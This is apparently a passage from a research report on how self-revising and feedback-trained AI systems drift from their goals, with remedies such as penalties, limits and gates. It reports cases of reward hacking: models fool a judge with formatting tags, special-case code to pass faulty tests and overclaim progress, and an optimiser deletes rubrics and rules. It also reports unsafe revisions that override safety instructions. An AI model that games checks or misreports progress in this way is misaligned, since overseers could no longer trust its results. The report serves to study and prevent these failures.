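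Three recent models (Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna) completed 47.2% of the test tasks after revising themselves, compared with 35.7% without revision. The self-revising agents behaved unsafely in 316 of 720 tests, while their partners did so in none.

The second comparison is less decisive than it looks, because Das and colleagues searched for cases in which the self-revising agent failed and its partner stayed safe. An automated process rewrote the tasks up to five times to find them. The 316 failures show that ordinary requests can lead to harmful revisions without an attacker, but 44% is not an estimate of how often this happens.

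The results across all the task versions the search tried are more informative. The self-revising agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and their partners failed 833 (24%). In 514 attempts only the self-revising agent failed, and in 242 only its partner did. If revision never made an agent safer and chance differences were equally likely in both directions, chance would explain about 242 of the 514. The other 272 or so are too many to be luck, but they may overstate the effect of revision because the search kept adjusting the tasks to make the self-revising agent fail.

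A language model also judged whether each failure in the selected tests came from an earlier revision. In one of the clearer cases, an agent had rewritten a tool to remove private details only on request instead of by default. In others, a rule that had helped with one task came to apply to all future tasks and overrode a safety instruction. Das and colleagues acknowledge that they can use their comparison to attribute a failure only to self-revision as a whole. To attribute it to one change, they would have to compare two agents that differed only in that change.

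SEABench comes closer to proxy drift than the studies of harmless memories, because task completion was the only feedback and it rose while safety fell. A judge who also considered privacy would have rejected the new version of the tool. But an overly broad rule could have come from a practice task that the agent did perfectly well. In that case, more complete feedback on the task would not have exposed the problem, and someone would have had to examine the rule itself.

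### A prompt that stopped finding patients

Rewriting a prompt to improve its test results can also go wrong when there are too few cases to learn from. Cagan, Fard and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection*, report an example from Massachusetts General Hospital. The task was to read a clinical note and decide whether the patient had a given symptom. A program called Pythia revised the prompt for Llama 3.1, a model with 70 billion parameters whose weights never changed. The starting prompt contained only the symptom's name.

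In each of seven iterations, Pythia tested the current prompt on 200 development notes that clinicians had labelled. It measured sensitivity, the share of notes with the symptom that the prompt found, and specificity, the share of notes without the symptom that the prompt correctly rejected. If either was below its target, the model wrote a critique of each relevant error and then a new prompt. The researchers checked the prompts on a validation set of another 200 notes.

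Long COVID brain fog appeared in only 3% of notes, or about six in each set of 200. On the validation notes, sensitivity to brain fog swung between 100% and zero. In the third and sixth iterations, the prompt detected no cases, yet its accuracy was 95–97%. Answering "no" for every note would be correct for about 194 of 200, so accuracy could hardly reveal the failure.

The researchers then added a guiding agent that instructed Pythia to switch approaches whenever an iteration brought no improvement. The table gives F1 scores on the validation notes. F1 combines the share of real cases found with the share of positive answers that are correct, and is zero if the prompt finds no real cases.

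| Symptom | Share of notes | First iteration | Seventh iteration | Best with guiding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog | 3% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Chest pain | 12% | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Shortness of breath | 23% | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.75 |

For brain fog, the guiding agent raised F1 to 0.47 on the development notes, but F1 fell to zero on the validation notes. The agent had helped Pythia fit the six or so development cases more closely, but Pythia had not learned to recognise others. For the two more common symptoms, the agent's best results beat those of the unguided seventh iteration, so the harm was limited to brain fog.

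Keeping the prompt with the best development score worked better. For all three symptoms, that was the first iteration, so the later rewriting contributed nothing. It was also a cautious choice for brain fog, where the second iteration would have scored 0.44 on the validation notes.

According to the paper, Pythia worked toward targets for both sensitivity and specificity, so it was not pursuing accuracy as a proxy. Each attempt to correct one kind of error overshot and produced the other kind. With six cases, a single case changes sensitivity by 17 percentage points. The hospital group's own summary, CLAI's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), suggests instead that the system raised its scores by becoming more conservative until it detected nothing, but a prompt that found no cases in the development notes would have missed the sensitivity target.

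High accuracy therefore hid the failure but did not cause it. The guided run on brain fog is closer to proxy drift, because the score on 200 development notes, which stood in for performance on all other notes, rose while that performance collapsed. Loss of caution was not a factor, since nobody asked the model to do anything harmful.

### Correct code and faulty tests

Feedback can also make an agent's work worse within a single session. This is self-revision only if the agent keeps something from the session, but it shows how strongly a model may follow a false signal before anyone stores the result. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 184 programming problems. It swapped the expected answers of two tests that the model could receive as feedback, which made both tests wrong. The model wrote a program, saw the result of one failing test, and revised the program, up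 to eight times. A separate set of correct tests, which the model never saw, measured whether the program worked.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68.9% of the problems on its first attempt and 51.2% after eight revisions. GPT-5 fell from 82.4% to 71.4% after one revision and finished at 78.1%. GPT-5 often undid a bad change when the next test was correct, while Claude's errors more often accumulated. When all the tests were correct, Claude's results on the same kind of problem improved from turn to turn.

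In one example, the task was to decide whether a number is prime. The task defined a prime as greater than 1, but a faulty test treated 0 as prime, and the model added a special case to return that answer. Such explicit exceptions were relatively rare. The most common error for most models was to reinterpret the whole problem so that the faulty test made sense, which is harder for a reviewer to notice.

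This is a small example of proxy failure. The model changes a correct program to satisfy a faulty test, when a perfect judge would have told it to leave the program alone. If a coding agent then saved a note such as "treat 0 as prime in this project", the error would persist beyond the session.

Training on accurate test results can make a model more vulnerable to faulty ones. Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to improve its programs in response to feedback. It became better at programming, but it also changed its code to satisfy a faulty test in 855 revisions, up from 229 before training. Part of that increase may reflect greater skill, because the researchers counted a revision only if the program also passed all the correct tests in the feedback set. When they added examples with faulty tests to the training data, the number fell to 85. Over eight revisions,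 that model's success rate on the problems with faulty tests rose from 47.7% to 50.5%, while the rate for the model trained without those examples fell from 47.0% to 41.4%.

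## Whether further feedback corrects the drift or compounds it

A false signal can spoil an agent's work within one session, but a product stays in use for months, so later feedback may expose the mistake. Cursor and Meta, which both retrain models on live feedback, argue that it usually does. The opposing worry is that each revision also affects the evidence used for the next, so an early error can grow.

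### The argument for correction

Jackson and colleagues concede that live training gives Composer, Cursor's coding agent, more ways to exploit its reward, because it may be able to exploit any fault in how the company collects or scores its data. But they think exploits are harder to get away with than in a simulated environment, where a model that cheats gets a higher score and there is no check outside the benchmark. Suppose a model in live use learns to split code into needlessly small functions because a complexity metric rewards them. A programmer has to work with the result and may well object. The company can therefore treat each attempted exploit as a bug report and use it to repair its training.

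Nie and colleagues make a similar claim about Meta's character model. In conversations with internal testers, unnecessary refusals rose above 30% in versions 5 and 6, then settled at around 20% by version 15. Replies that broke a character's instructions rose from 17.9% in version 4 to 22.2% in version 5, then fell to 5.8% by version 8. The team calls this self-correcting behaviour and considers the process "fundamentally stable and convergent", provided that developers monitor many measures and have effective remedies.

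Both arguments depend on four conditions. The failure must produce a signal that someone can see, and the signal must arrive before the damage is hard to undo. Developers must then trace the signal to its cause. The repair must also change the faulty measure as well as the behaviour, or the next round of training will bring the behaviour back.

### Whether anyone sees the failure

Composer's broken tool calls and needless questions both showed up in Cursor's data. But Jackson and colleagues credit the company's monitoring, not complaints from programmers, with revealing the drop in editing. Their example therefore supports counting edits separately more than it supports relying on unforgiving users.

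Meta's evidence has a related limit, because it covers only what the team had decided to count: refusals, preachy replies, emojis and broken instructions. These measures recovered after bad versions, which shows that Meta could correct what it tracked but gives little evidence about qualities it did not track.

Some feedback loops produce no useful signal. Kongsilp's self-judging shopping agents did not recover, and neither did the agents that lost caution by storing harmless memories. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes agents that wrote both a policy for playing a video game and the tests for it. In all 35 valid combinations of model and game, the final policy scored at least 0.70 on the agent's own tests, yet 15 of the 35 policies played worse than random. Some agents had found a useful policy but lost it in later edits, and their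 revised tests rested on the same mistaken assumptions as the new policy.

A stronger judge does not necessarily help. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had an agent repeatedly revise work whose success depended on simulated users it could not observe. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of them brought no gain or a loss. When the agent itself decided which changes to keep, it kept all of them, and its results fell 19% from their best. Park and Choi then used a stronger judge, which read the full work, each change and its own past verdicts. Of the changes it accepted, 44% made the results worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements.

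On a task where the work itself showed whether it had succeeded, the same judge stopped mistaking failures for progress. On the original task, a gate with access to the simulated users' results worked better than the agent's self-assessment. Telling the agent only whether this gate had accepted a change worked almost as well as giving it the numbers, with average results of 110.0 and 113.0 respectively, so the benefit seems to have come from the gate's access to the users' results. The pilot was small, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but it fits the earlier point that a customer's thanks cannot reveal a fault the customer never saw.

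### Finding the cause and undoing the damage

Developers can see a failure without knowing what caused it. OpenAI noticed ChatGPT's sycophancy within days of the April 2025 release, but it could state part of its explanation only as a belief. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), a study of an agent in commercial use, found that the agent's performance also changed at times when no release was recorded. A developer who compared only the scores before and after each release could have blamed or credited the wrong revision.

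Cursor and Meta have both corrected their measures as well as their models' behaviour. Cursor changed how it scored broken tool calls and missing edits. When Meta's character model answered Hindi speakers in English, Nie and colleagues found that the reward model was biased toward English replies, and they collected more preference pairs to correct it. They also refitted the reward model as new data came in. The November reward model agreed with annotators' choices from late December 2024 on 61.9% of finished conversations, and the December model agreed on 74.2%. Refitting brings the measure closer to the annotators' judgement but cannot correct the annotators' own mistakes.

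Repairing a faulty measure may not correct a model that has already trained on it. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested repeatedly refitting the proxy, whose benefit Gao, Schulman and Hilton had only calculated. As in the earlier experiment, a large reward model supplied the gold scores in place of human judgement. In each of four rounds, a small language model wrote new answers, the large model chose between them, and the researchers trained a new proxy on those choices and a policy against that proxy.

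Keeping all the preference data and restarting the policy from the original model each round narrowed the gap between proxy and gold scores. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. When each round instead continued from the previous policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover, with an average gold score no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. Runs that combined the preference data in the same way but restarted from the original model improved every time.

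Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to prolonged training, which made the policy's answers less varied. A fresh reward model can reinforce a better answer only if the policy still produces one. The study used small models and simulated preferences, but the comparison suggests that developers should keep an undamaged version of the model to return to. Meta's training process starts from the general Llama 3.1 model, which offers some protection, although replies from earlier character models still enter the training data. OpenAI restored an earlier ChatGPT model, but that model was also somewhat sycophantic.

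The self-correction argument is therefore strongest for failures that developers count separately from the reward and catch early, and weakest for invalid tickets, false beliefs and other harms that nobody notices for months.

### What an automatic gate can guarantee

An acceptance gate would keep drift from compounding if it accepted only real improvements. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, ask whether any automated gate can do this without rejecting some real improvements. They represent the current agent and a proposed revision as programs $p$ and $q$. The gate $V$ is a program that must always finish and return 1 for "accept" or 0 for "reject". The true score $J$ may be impossible to compute, because it can depend on everything a program would ever do. A gate is sound if it accepts only revisions with $J(q)>J(p)$, and complete if it accepts every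 such revision.

They prove that no gate is both. Let a program's true score be 1 if it eventually outputs 1 on a certain input, and 0 otherwise, and suppose the current agent $p$ outputs 0. A revision $q$ can run the gate on itself and output the opposite of the verdict, $1-V(p,q)$.

If the gate accepts $q$, then $q$ outputs 0 and is no better than the current agent. If the gate rejects $q$, then $q$ outputs 1 and the gate has blocked a real improvement. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way. The impossibility also holds for randomized gates that err at most a third of the time, and for procedures that only have to find one improvement among many proposals.

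Either guarantee is easy alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. A gate that requires a mathematical proof of improvement is sound and more useful, but it misses infinitely many real improvements. The theorem does not cover a gate that takes input from a person. It concerns a guarantee over all possible revisions, so it gives no reason to think that an ordinary revision behaves like $q$.

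Practical tests avoid the problem by setting limits. Suppose the gate runs each program for at most $T$ steps, checks a fixed number of proposals, and limits the time for producing each one. It can then check every proposal and accept only a revision that raises the time-limited score, so it will find such a revision whenever the proposals include one. The contrary program no longer works, because running the whole gate inside itself would take more than $T$ steps. However, the guarantee now covers only the time-limited score.

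### A chain of approved updates that loses half the tasks

Moser and colleagues show that even a gate that measures the time-limited score exactly can approve a series of harmful updates. In their Proposition 2, the agent initially solves all $2k$ tasks correctly, but too slowly to count toward that score. Each update makes the agent fast enough on one task but causes it to fail another. After $i$ updates, the time-limited score is $i$ and the true number of successes is $2k-i$.

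Suppose a travel assistant is tested on six bookings, with a limit of one minute for each. At first it checks every detail with the airline and gets all six right, but it scores zero because each booking takes two minutes.

| Updates accepted | Fast and correct | Slow and correct | Wrong | Time-limited score | True successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | none | 0 | 6 |
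| 1 | 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 5, 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | none | 4, 5, 6 | 3 | 3 |

This follows the paper's construction with $k=3$. The first update uses bookings 1 and 6, the second 2 and 5, and the third 3 and 4. Each update takes two slow, correct bookings and makes one fast and the other wrong. For any $k$, the time-limited score rises from 0 to $k$ while true successes fall from $2k$ to $k$.

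The gate has applied its own standard correctly, and no revision was meant to deceive it. The two scores agree at the end, so an auditor who compared them only then would conclude that the time-limited test was accurate. Allowing two or three minutes per booking at any earlier stage would have revealed the loss. Moser and colleagues recommend running longer tests like this from time to time, but leave open how fast drift could grow if the source of revisions adapted to the schedule of these tests.

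The proposition proves that such a chain is possible but doesn't establish how often one occurs. Moser and colleagues chose each program by hand. The same gate would also accept an update that made booking 1 faster and broke nothing, so the outcome depends on which updates the revision process proposes. There is some reason to expect harmful trades, since skipping a check is often an easy way to save time.

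Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Gets Worse*, report rates, though only from simulations. They also explain why a gate's overall accuracy can mislead. For example, 100 policies might have true values that rise evenly from 0 to 1, and a verifier might value them all correctly except that it swaps the values of two neighbours. Its average error is about 0.0002. But if the revision process always proposes replacing the better neighbour with the worse one, every update the verifier approves makes the policy worse.

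In 51 of 90 test decisions from two poker games and a set of multi-agent games, none of the updates the verifier rated best were among those that were actually best. In another poker test, 2.5% of approved updates did harm when the other players had one step to respond, and 51.7% did harm when they had eight. The verifier stayed fixed while the other players adapted. Poker opponents gain by exploiting a player's new habits, so these rates probably overstate the risk from ordinary customers, though customers also respond to a system.

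### Predictions that change what they predict

When a bank predicts that a borrower may default, it charges a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such a prediction performative, because it influences the outcome it describes. A model retrained on the new outcomes then learns partly from the effects of its own predictions.

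Their simplest example, a biased coin, can be restated for a hotel. Suppose 70% of customers would like the hotel if the travel assistant described it neutrally. The assistant describes a hotel more warmly when it predicts higher approval, and each percentage point of predicted approval above 50% adds 0.2 points to actual approval. A prediction of 70% therefore produces 74% approval. After retraining, the assistant predicts 74%, which produces 74.8%, and with further retraining both prediction and approval settle at 75%.

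Retraining can reach a point where the prediction is exactly right and further retraining changes nothing, which Perdomo and colleagues call performative stability. They prove that retraining reaches such a point if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the measure of error is suitably well behaved; otherwise it may never settle. A stable prediction matches what customers think after the assistant has influenced them, but doesn't show what they would have thought otherwise.

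A system can also reduce its error by moving away from a stable prediction when doing so makes people easier to predict. If the assistant predicted about 83% approval, actual approval would be about 77%, but the average squared error would still fall from 0.188 to 0.183 because more customers would agree with one another.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study when a system learns to cause auto-induced distributional shift, a change in its incoming data caused by its own behaviour. A news recommender can cause this shift by changing readers' interests or by driving away the readers it predicts badly. The shift can also be desirable, as when a collision warning prevents the crash it predicted.

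A recommender trained on one prediction at a time has little chance to learn that changing its readers can improve its later performance. Krueger and colleagues added an outer loop that trained several recommenders in parallel and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With this loop, readers' interests in their news simulation changed earlier and faster. The loop selected for whatever had raised performance, including changes to the readers. The researchers also tried rotating the recommenders among different groups of readers, so that none would benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked in simple tests but not in the news simulation.

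The simulation had the shift built in, so it shows that selection can speed up the shift but doesn't measure how large it is in real products. But product trials have a similar structure. When a company tests a new model on users for a week and keeps it if engagement rises, the measured engagement includes the effect of any habits the model has created in those users.

### Whether retraining forgets an early error

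Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives the strongest theoretical reason to expect correction. He assumes that people's responses contain some component that does not depend on the model, such as the quality of a video. Retraining then follows

$$f_{t+1}=\frac{\alpha f^*+\beta f_t}{1+\delta}$$

where $f_t$ is the model's prediction in round $t$, $f^*$ is the stable signal, $\alpha$ is its strength, $\beta$ is the strength of the model's own influence, and $\delta$ is a penalty that shrinks the predictions. Each round multiplies the distance from the final prediction by $\beta/(1+\delta)$.

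Suppose clicks depend 90% on how prominently a platform displays a video and 10% on its quality. With no penalty, 35% of an initial error remains after ten rounds and about 10% after 22. If $\beta$ were 1.5, the error would grow by half each round, but with a penalty of $\delta=1$ it would shrink by a quarter each round. The penalty changes the size of the predictions but preserves the ranking of the videos, so even a weak stable signal can eventually overcome a strong feedback effect.

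But "stable" means only that the signal does not depend on the model. If customers reliably prefer a cheerful confirmation to a question about their passport, whichever version of the model sends it, that preference is a stable signal, and retraining will move the model toward it. Hardt shows that a loop's early influence can fade, but not that the people giving feedback respond to what matters.

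The ranking can also go wrong if the feedback is stronger for some items than for others. Suppose one hotel has a stable signal of 0.6 and a feedback strength of 0.2, while another has 0.5 for both. Without a penalty, their predictions settle at $0.6/(1-0.2)=0.75$ and $0.5/(1-0.5)=1$, so the second hotel ranks above the better one because it gains more from promotion.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) considers a loop in which users' tastes also change. In each round, users choose among the model's outputs, the model trains on the chosen ones, and users' preferences move toward what the model now produces. If the model trains only on chosen outputs, an output with a large enough early advantage eventually replaces all the others, so which one remains depends on the starting point.

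The choices can amplify a preference even if tastes stay fixed. Suppose half of an assistant's replies are cheerful and half are careful, and users choose between two random replies, preferring a cheerful one to a careful one 60% of the time. If $c$ is the share of cheerful replies, training on the chosen replies changes it to

$$c+0.2\,c(1-c)$$

The share rises from 50% to 55% after one round and to 89% after ten, although the users' preference never exceeded 60%. If a fifth of the training data always came from an outside collection with equal numbers of each, the share would settle at about 68%.

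Wei and colleagues prove that, with enough outside data, the loop reaches the same final state wherever it starts, even when tastes change. Their proof uses a conservative bound, which requires outside data to make up more than five-sixths of the training set even when users choose almost at random. Hardt finds that for language models trained on a mix of fresh human text and their own output, any fixed share of fresh text is enough in the long run. His result does not cover users selecting among outputs, and this selection amplifies the preference in Wei and colleagues' model. In both cases, the outside data determine where the loop ends, so they must contain the quality that developers want to preserve.

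### Telling a correcting loop from a compounding one

Comparing each version only with the previous one can hide a gradual loss, so it is better to compare each with a fixed early version, using a check that never influences training and allows more time than the routine tests. Feedback is correcting the drift if compliance returns to at least its earlier level after a failure. It is compounding the drift if new versions keep beating their predecessors on the proxy while falling further behind the early version on the check. For example, Nie and colleagues describe the surge in emojis in Meta's versions 11 and 12 as corrected, but the share of replies with emojis still ended more than three times as high as in version 1. A comparison with version 12 alone would have missed this increase, though it is not necessarily a failure, since users may have liked it.

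The check's results have to stay comparable over time. *Reliability of AI Agents* describes a commercial agent that had improved, but changes in reviewers hid the improvement. A similar change could just as easily hide a decline. Having the same reviewers grade old and new outputs together, without knowing which is which, would avoid this.

The ratio of each change to the previous one also shows whether the loop is settling (below 1) or its changes are growing (above 1). The hotel prediction rose by 4 points and then by 0.8, a ratio of 0.2, which is exactly the strength of the feedback in that example. Hardt proves that, under his assumptions, two consecutive updates are enough to recover this strength. The estimate fails if users or the market are changing for other reasons, so in practice a developer would need more than two updates.

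A company could also run the same revision process from two different starting models, with separate groups of users. If the two systems become more alike, the effects of early accidents are fading, but if each system's early habits become more pronounced, the feedback loop is reinforcing them. The systems could still converge on the same flattering style, so this test needs the independent check as well.

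Existing users are a poor sample for judging such effects. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in the worst case, the people in a sample fulfil a model's predictions while the wider population does the opposite. If approval rises among long-standing users but falls among newcomers, the long-standing users may have adapted to the system, or the dissatisfied ones may have left. Following everyone who joined in a given month, including those who later stopped using the product, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

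Finally, developers can watch what happens after a repair. If they changed only the behaviour, for example by adding an instruction to ask for passport details, retraining on the old reward will keep counteracting the change, and the assistant may ask a little less often after each round. If they also corrected the reward, the repair should last through later rounds.

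## Ways to keep hard-to-measure constraints in force

Developers should expect drift when a system is revised in response to feedback, some feedback is much easier to collect than the rest, the easy feedback is not the most important, and the system can satisfy it without meeting the true constraint. Each remedy below weakens at least one of these conditions or limits the damage when drift still happens. All of them have drawbacks, and several work only if someone can still measure the constraint occasionally.

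### Staying close to an earlier model

The most common remedy loosens the link between revisions and feedback. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard form, in which training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference policy, often the model as it was before this training began, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, uses the known solution to this problem:

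$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

If two answers are equally likely under the reference policy, the one with the higher proxy score ends up more likely, whatever the value of $\beta$. Suppose the travel assistant's reference version gives a careful reply 90% of the time and a quick, cheerful one 10%, and the cheerful reply scores 1 point higher. The cheerful reply's share rises to 45% with $\beta=0.5$ and to 23% with $\beta=1$. A larger $\beta$, which means a stronger penalty, makes the shift smaller but doesn't reverse it.

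A company that retrains every month also has to choose a reference model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) shows that if each round uses the previous round's model as the reference, the best policy after $i$ rounds is the same as after one round with a penalty of $\beta/i$. With $\beta=1$, the cheerful share would rise from 10% to 23% after one month and 98% after six. If the company kept the launch version as the reference and the scores didn't change, the share would stay at 23%.

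Moving the reference model can still be useful. Ackermann and colleagues reset it several times within one training run on a summarisation task. A larger reward model then scored the trained model's summaries above the reference summaries 78.1% of the time, up from 62.2% with a fixed reference model.

They also tested the penalty itself by training small Qwen models on school mathematics problems, with another language model as the judge. Without the penalty, the policy learned to fool the judge with stray brackets and formatting tags. The true accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without the penalty but rose to 55.5% with it. When a program checked the answers instead, the penalty lowered a 0.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2% and hardly affected the larger model's. Some developers now omit the penalty for tasks that a program can check.

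The penalty also preserves the reference model's faults. In one setting of *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), ordinary training was already reducing the share of answers that were wrong but accepted. A stronger penalty held that share at its starting level, and accuracy dropped from 97.8% to 82.1%. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty "a last-resort hedge", because it limits the damage a bad proxy can do but does not correct the proxy.

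### A limit in place of a weight

When developers add thanks and ticket validity into one score, enough thanks can make up for an invalid ticket. Constrained optimisation prevents this by maximising thanks while requiring at least 97% of tickets to be valid. The influence of validity then depends on whether the assistant is meeting that requirement rather than on a weight somebody guessed. Priority-preserving updates also protect a primary goal, but one answer at a time, whereas a limit applies to the average.

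The usual method is to train on thanks plus $\lambda$ times validity, where the multiplier $\lambda$ rises while the limit is breached:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(0.97-v)\big)$$

Here $v$ is the measured share of valid tickets and $\eta$ sets how fast the multiplier reacts. If $\lambda$ starts at 1, $\eta$ is 10, and two successive checks find 92% and then 95% of tickets valid, then

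$$\lambda=1+10\,(0.97-0.92)=1.5$$
$$\lambda=1.5+10\,(0.97-0.95)=1.7$$

Suppose skipping the passport question adds 0.12 to the expected thanks and takes 0.10 off the chance of a valid ticket. Training favours skipping at $\lambda=1$, where it gains 0.02, but favours asking at $\lambda=1.5$, where skipping loses 0.03. When validity gets back to 97%, the multiplier $\lambda$ keeps its value, and it falls only while validity is above that limit. Methods that shrink the weight of nearly met goals would weaken the validity signal again as soon as validity recovered.

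The multiplier reacts only after a breach, so a careful developer would set the limit somewhat above the real requirement. It also reacts to noise, and with 400 checked bookings per update, the measured share has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. Validity could also be 97% overall while most customers with two surnames get tickets the airline refuses, unless that group has its own limit. Like any other weight, the multiplier has no effect when every draft for a request is invalid.

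The more basic difficulty is that $\lambda$ depends on $v$, which is a measurement. A KL penalty is mathematically the same device, since with a suitable multiplier it is equivalent to a limit on how far the policy may move, as *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out. Software can estimate that distance from the models' probabilities, but determining whether a ticket is valid requires a separate check. If that check compares names but ignores connection times, an assistant that books impossible connections will appear to be well within its limit.

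Some constraints are better enforced outside training. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, argue that retraining cannot by itself guarantee behaviour that depends on the user, the task and the surroundings, because nobody can list every situation in advance. They want mechanisms that observe a model and correct it as it runs. A very simple example is a rule in code that blocks tickets in the wrong name. Retraining the model doesn't weaken this rule as long as the revision process can't edit it.

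### Fresh expert judgments

A proxy fails when outputs can satisfy it without being good. Developers can make this harder by updating the proxy as the policy changes. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, a preprint dated June 2026, tests how much expert effort these updates require. In its two experiments, Qwen3-8B learned to write short stories with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert, and Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to plan experiments in AI alignment research with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert.

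The researchers first trained each model directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 graded outputs. This raised scores on a 100-point scale by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans, and they treated those gains as the most that training could achieve. Then they measured how much of each gain they could recover with cheaper methods that used a weaker model for everyday grading.

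| Everyday grader | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 8% | 39% |
| Updated by rewriting its scoring guide | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert grades | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Retrained on new expert grades, small batches | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Retrained on new expert grades, large batches | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

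The figures for the grader without updates overstate how well it works, because the researchers used expert grades to pick the best version before it got worse. Rewriting the scoring guide helped the story writer the first time, but later rewrites barely helped. For the research plans, rewriting the guide did no better than leaving the grader unchanged.

Retraining the grader worked much better, but only when it learned from the expert's written comments. A grader that learned from the scores alone lost its accuracy within 200 training steps of each update. Comments alone were as useful as comments and scores together. This is encouraging for products, since people often find it easier to explain what is wrong with an answer than to score it consistently.

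For stories, the grader still required 3,000 expert reviews at the start and 1,500 more after every 500 training steps. At 15 minutes per story, a human editor would need 750 hours for the first batch and 375 for each later one. The researchers also found it difficult to undo the damage once a policy had learned to exploit its grader, so the grader has to be updated before that happens. They ran each method only once or twice and used a language model as the expert, so the saving in effort is more certain than the quality of the result.

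### A gate that accepted a deleted rubric

An acceptance gate can reject a revision that the feedback favoured if it checks something the feedback left out. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a field report on several months of running automatic prompt optimizers in production, describes a gate that lacked such a check.

In an early prototype, a language model judge rated codebases from 1 to 5 on qualities such as readability and robustness. Wahi compared its ratings with reference ratings, some from senior engineers and most from a model tuned to agree with those engineers. A second model repeatedly rewrote the judge's instructions, and software kept the version with the smallest average error.

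One rewrite replaced the whole scoring rubric with a placeholder. With nothing to grade against, the judge returned prose without ratings. The software that read its replies ran into errors and silently filled in a 3 for every quality. The original judge had given many 4s and 5s, and a flat 3 was closer to the reference ratings. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the gate accepted the change.

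For example, suppose experts rate four codebases 2, 3, 3 and 4, and the judge gives them 4, 4, 4 and 5. The judge correctly identifies the best one but is off by 1.25 points on average. A judge that always gives 3 is off by only 0.5 points on average but cannot tell any of them apart. The error-handling code had become the entire measure, although nobody had thought of it as part of the measure.

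The optimizer exploited other faults too. A data-import bug had marked some faulty contracts as compliant, so an agent that correctly reported missing tax clauses appeared to be wrong. The optimizer responded by deleting the tax rules from the agent's prompt. In another case, it made an agent fill its explanations with words the judge scored highly. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding defects.

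Wahi first tried to improve the judge by rewriting its rubric, but after four rounds, exact agreement with the reference ratings had fallen from 46.3% to 42.6%. Wahi then required the judge to write its reasons before its score, without changing the rubric, and agreement rose to 51.9%.

The later system, called PROCTOR, separates proposing a change from applying it. One model diagnoses failures but may not write any prompt text. Another drafts an edit but cannot run tests or apply its own work. A third, the Teacher, grades the draft. Only a coordinating agent can run the evaluations and change the prompt. If $S$ is the current prompt and $p$ a proposed edit, the system applies the edit only if

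$$M(p)=1\ \text{ and }\ T(p)=1$$

and keeps it only if

$$R(S\oplus p)\ \ge\ R(S)$$

where $S\oplus p$ is the edited prompt, $T$ is the Teacher's verdict and $R$ is the pass rate on the training cases. $M$ stands for a set of mechanical checks. They cap the number of edits and examples, look for added instructions to use tools, and confirm that the prompt still loads and asks for the same output format. A mechanical rejection is final even if the Teacher approves.

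The system also sets aside test cases that the proposing and grading models never see. It raises an alarm when the training pass rate $R_{\text{tr}}$ goes up from one iteration to the next and the held-out rate $R_{\text{te}}$ does not:

$$R_{\text{tr}}^{(k)}>R_{\text{tr}}^{(k-1)}\ \text{ and }\ R_{\text{te}}^{(k)}\le R_{\text{te}}^{(k-1)}$$

On the largest set of cases, the rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases. Wahi takes this as evidence of real improvement, but 10.5 points is two cases out of 19, and running the same prompt twice could change the result by one case. The other held-out sets had only four to eight cases, and Wahi held out no cases from sets of fewer than 20.

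In about 50 iterations, the gates logged 13 rejections and reversals. Six were edits that the Teacher had approved but that lowered the pass rate, once from 88.9% to 33.3%. The log also includes the deleted rubric, although Wahi writes elsewhere that only a human audit caught it, so the count is not a reliable measure of what automatic checks can catch.

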